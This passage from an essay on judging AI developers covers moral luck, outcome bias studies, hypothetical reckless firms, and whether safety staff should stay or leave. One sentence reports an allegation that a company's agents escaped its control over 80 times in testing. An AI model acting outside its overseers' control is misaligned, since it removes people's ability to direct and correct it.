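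The government also got used to its doubters. James Thomson, who had worked in the White House, recalled President Johnson greeting one of them with "here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Once everyone expects a person to object, they can admire her for it and ignore what she says. She is harder to ignore if her managers know that she will leave under certain conditions.

People can lose their jobs for objecting, though it is hard to say how often. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. No evidence has emerged that the company was punishing them for objecting. But Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, said it had disclosed too little about what they were supposed to have done. Staff who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer to say nothing.

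Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, challenges engineers who claim to be changing a company from inside to show what they have changed. He adds that Coxon tried this at Anthropic and failed. Coxon is a poor example, since he spent only four months there and did not publicly claim that the company had rejected a proposal of his. But the challenge is fair, and someone who has stayed for two years should be able to name a release she delayed or a test that exists because of her.

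Whether to stay or leave often depends on the job. A capabilities researcher who thinks his company should stop has a strong reason to leave, because his daily work adds to the danger whatever he says in meetings. A safety researcher whose objections sometimes succeed has a better reason to stay, as long as she raises them with people who can act on them. If her objections stop succeeding, she should tell her managers what would make her stay and set a deadline. If the deadline passes and she leaves, she should publish as much of her reasoning as she lawfully can.

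## Judging the builders after the outcome is known

A developer that takes a 10 percent risk of catastrophe will avoid catastrophe nine times out of ten, and people will then judge the developer knowing that nothing went wrong. It is hard to say how much that knowledge should affect their judgment. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, which arises when moral judgment depends on outcomes or circumstances that the person did not control.

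### The careless drivers and the painter

In *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to get his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he has only a little carelessness to regret. If two drivers neglect their brakes in the same way and only one kills a child, most of us would blame that driver far more, even though neither controlled where the child ran.

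This reaction conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, which says that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors they control. The principle seems obvious in simple cases. If you learn that a woman stepped on your toes because somebody pushed her, you stop blaming her. But the principle also implies that the two drivers deserve the same blame.

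Nagel thought the conflict might have no solution, because luck affects much more than results. It determines which moral tests people face, since a man who became a concentration camp officer might have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. It also shapes people's characters, so if we set aside everything people don't control, nothing is left to judge.

Bernard Williams looked at luck from the point of view of the person who acts. His essay, which Information Philosopher reproduces, imagines a version of the painter Gauguin who cares about his family but abandons them to paint. He can't know beforehand whether he will produce anything worthwhile, and Williams argues that only success can justify his choice. Williams also describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a passenger beside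 him would not feel. Friends will rightly tell him that he wasn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed too easily.

### Whether the outcome changes the blame

Michael Zimmerman denies that luck in how an action turns out makes anyone more blameworthy. He distinguishes what people are responsible for (the scope of their responsibility) from how much blame they deserve (its degree). *A Modal Solution to the Problem of Moral Luck* applies the distinction to two people who shoot at a target, knowing that two girls are playing nearby. One girl comes out of the bushes and one shooter's bullet kills her. On Zimmerman's view, only that shooter is responsible for a death, but both took the same risk and are equally to blame.

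Zimmerman takes this reasoning further than most people would, arguing that a man who would have committed a murder, but was too deaf to hear the insult that would have provoked him, is as blameworthy as a murderer. By the same reasoning, a critic who would have founded a reckless AI company with enough money is as much to blame as its founder. One can accept Zimmerman's view of results without accepting this further claim, because the two shooters made the same choice, whereas the critic never had to choose.

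Other philosophers accept that outcomes affect blame. Michael Otsuka argues that people are blameworthy only if they could have avoided all blame, but that those who choose to gamble become more blameworthy if the gamble goes badly. A reckless driver could have driven carefully, so he can't complain about his bad luck. Otsuka supports this by pointing out that a victim may reasonably feel more resentment than someone who narrowly escaped harm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that greater resentment could be understandable without being justified.

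Susan Wolf's answer keeps most of our reactions without making blame depend on luck. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice requires. The driver who killed the child should offer her family more than the other driver owes anyone, although both were equally careless. This seems the best of the answers, and it fits well with Zimmerman's distinction.

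Critics object that we also judge the unlucky driver to be worse, and don't just want him to feel worse. Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery suggest a reply. People who compared a harmful case with a harmless one tended to blame both agents equally. People who saw only one case blamed the agent more when the harm was greater, but almost entirely because they assumed he had been more negligent, which they seem to have guessed from the result.

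### Two developers and one disaster

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a model it knows has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Each could have cut the risk to 1 percent by testing for another six months, so both are reckless. Birch's model does no harm, but Alder's causes a disaster that kills a million people.

On Zimmerman's view, Alder's executives are responsible for a million deaths and Birch's only for the danger they created, but the two groups are equally blameworthy. Otsuka would blame Alder's executives more. Zimmerman's verdict is more useful to anyone deciding whom to trust with the next model, because Birch's executives have shown the same willingness to take the risk as Alder's.

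The law would treat the companies very differently. Alder would owe compensation, and its executives could face manslaughter charges, while Birch's could face at most a minor charge of endangering people. The philosopher Henning Jensen defends treating equally careless people differently in this way. He argues that everyone takes some risks, and that we could hardly function if we blamed each other fully for all of them. This is persuasive for drivers but not for Birch, because hardly anyone takes a 10 percent risk of killing a million people, and a society could punish everyone who does and still function.

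Penalizing companies this size only after the harm occurs is also a poor way to deter them. If a court awarded $10 million for each death, Alder would owe $10 trillion, more than six times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. Alder would go bankrupt after paying a fraction of that, and Birch would pay nothing. A regulator that charged for the expected harm before release would bill each company $1 trillion, and both would presumably decide to keep testing.

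Alder's executives should feel guilty about the deaths, while Birch's should feel guilty about the risk and react to Alder's disaster as though it had been their own near miss. Agent-regret fits people at Alder who did nothing wrong, such as a safety researcher who argued for the extra six months and prepared the model as carefully as she could. She may want to do something for the survivors, and it would be a mistake to tell her that the disaster had nothing to do with her.

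Williams suggests testing for agent-regret by asking whether a person's unease would disappear on learning that insurers had paid the victims. If one of Alder's founders considers the matter closed once the insurers have paid, he is treating the deaths as a business cost.

### Whether success can justify the gamble

Now suppose neither model does any harm and both help cure several cancers. Alder and Birch will say that events have proved them right.

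Nagel thinks success can sometimes change a moral verdict. He argues that if the American Revolution had failed and brought greater repression, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what their compatriots suffered, however noble the attempt. But he also thinks some things are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He gives no threshold, but taking a needless 10 percent risk of killing a million people is a strong candidate for such an act.

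Williams thinks Gauguin's family could still reproach him after he became a great painter, although Williams is often read as saying that success justifies everything. His example of a trustee is closer to the developers' position. A trustee may not gamble with money that belongs to young children, even if the children would receive all the winnings, and winning does not remove the objection. Alder and Birch gambled with other people's lives, so those people can still complain after the cures arrive.

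A careful developer might compare itself to another trustee, who finds the children's money in a failing bank and moves it to a safer one. She has acted well even if the second bank fails too. Whether the risk-reduction justification is sound, then, doesn't depend on the outcome.

The reason things went well also matters. Williams points out that if Gauguin had been injured on the way to Tahiti and never painted again, his project would have failed without showing that he was wrong about his talent. Similarly, AI might turn out to be safe because alignment was easier than expected. A company that had justified building AI on the grounds that it was careful would then have been lucky, because a careless rival's models would have been safe too.

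### How little survival proves

Surviving a gamble is weak evidence of how dangerous it was. The chance of a safe outcome is 90 percent if the risk of disaster is 10 percent, and 99 percent if the risk is 1 percent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should still give the 10 percent figure a probability of about 48 percent after a safe outcome. A disaster would raise that probability to 91 percent. It would take 31 safe outcomes in a row, from separate gambles of the same kind, to become 95 percent sure that the lower figure was right.

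People make the same mistake about nuclear weapons when they defend the Manhattan Project by pointing to the success of mutual assured destruction, the idea that no nuclear power will attack another because both would be destroyed. Nielsen calls the argument "incredibly short-sighted" because the weapons have existed for less than a human lifespan, and he suggests waiting to see whether deterrence lasts a thousand years. Mutual deterrence has been possible for only 77 years, since a second country got the bomb in 1949.

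| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of avoiding it for 77 years | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 37% |
| 1% | 46% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 3% | 10% | Less than 1 in a trillion |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence against a yearly risk of 3 percent, but it can't rule out 1 percent, which would make a nuclear war within the next century more likely than not. Even if the risk is tiny, to judge the outcome we would still need to know whether the bomb prevented a war. A long peace also wouldn't show that the physicists of 1943 chose well, since most of them were thinking about Germany.

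If the disaster is extinction, nobody will be left to condemn the builders, so anyone who judges them afterward will be judging a success. Imagine 100 worlds that each take a 10 percent risk of extinction and another 100 that each take a 90 percent risk. About 90 of the first group survive and about 10 of the second. Historians in any surviving world can write that the builders were right because everyone is still alive, and historians who reason this way would acquit the builders at any level of risk.

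Near misses are better evidence than the absence of a catastrophe, because they happen more often than disasters and leave witnesses. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If the allegation is true, investigators could learn from those cases.

### The outcome-bias experiments

People judge a decision partly by its outcome, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. An operation would relieve it and extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that he lived and −0.05 when told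 that he died. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore tried gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where no one could know more than the odds. A man could choose between $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, they rated him more highly if they learned that he would have lost the gamble.

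In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing packs of cards to bet on for both of them. Each student read about either two wins or two losses, then said how willing they would be to let the classmate choose again. Among those who read about wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less. Among those who read about losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less. Some of the losing classmates had made the better choice, because they abandoned an unknown pack after it produced a losing card.

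These studies were small, but in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The bias was larger than in the original: average ratings were about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, ratings were still 0.64 standard deviations higher, so knowing about the bias is evidently not enough to remove it.

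Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes relevant. When outsiders can't find out what the decision-makers knew, a disaster is reasonable evidence that they decided badly, which is why governments investigate space shuttle accidents. Outcomes can also improve estimates of the risk in later decisions of the same kind. The mistake is to count the outcome against people when we already know what evidence they had.

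### Judging from a record made beforehand

Baron and Hershey suggest re-examining a bad outcome from the decision-maker's position at the time. For a developer, this means asking what evidence about the risk it had or could easily have collected, which safer alternatives it rejected, and whether its precautions matched the danger it believed in. By this standard, the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb deserve credit for checking whether it could ignite the atmosphere, but not for the fact that it didn't.

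The record has to be made before the outcome is known, because memory is unreliable afterwards. In 1975 experiments by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know. Many people will say after an AI disaster that it was always obvious, though many of the same people may say the warnings were absurd if nothing happens.

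Outsiders who review a developer's risk estimate should therefore also record the alternatives the developer considered, its precautions and any objections from staff. They should grade the decision before anyone knows the result. Alder and Birch would then receive the same bad grade, and Birch would have to explain its grade even though its model did no harm.

Critics and defenders should also state their judgments before the outcome is known. Nagel observes that a parent who has left a baby in a running bath already knows, while racing upstairs, how the verdict on them will depend on what they find. A critic who thinks a release is reckless can say so at the time, and should not withdraw the criticism just because the release turns out to be harmless. A defender can say which accidents would be evidence that the developer had misjudged the risk, and which would only be bad luck.

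A developer that keeps no record, or hides the one it has, gives up its best defence against outcome bias. If its model then causes a disaster, outsiders will have little else to judge the developer by and may reasonably infer that it was careless.
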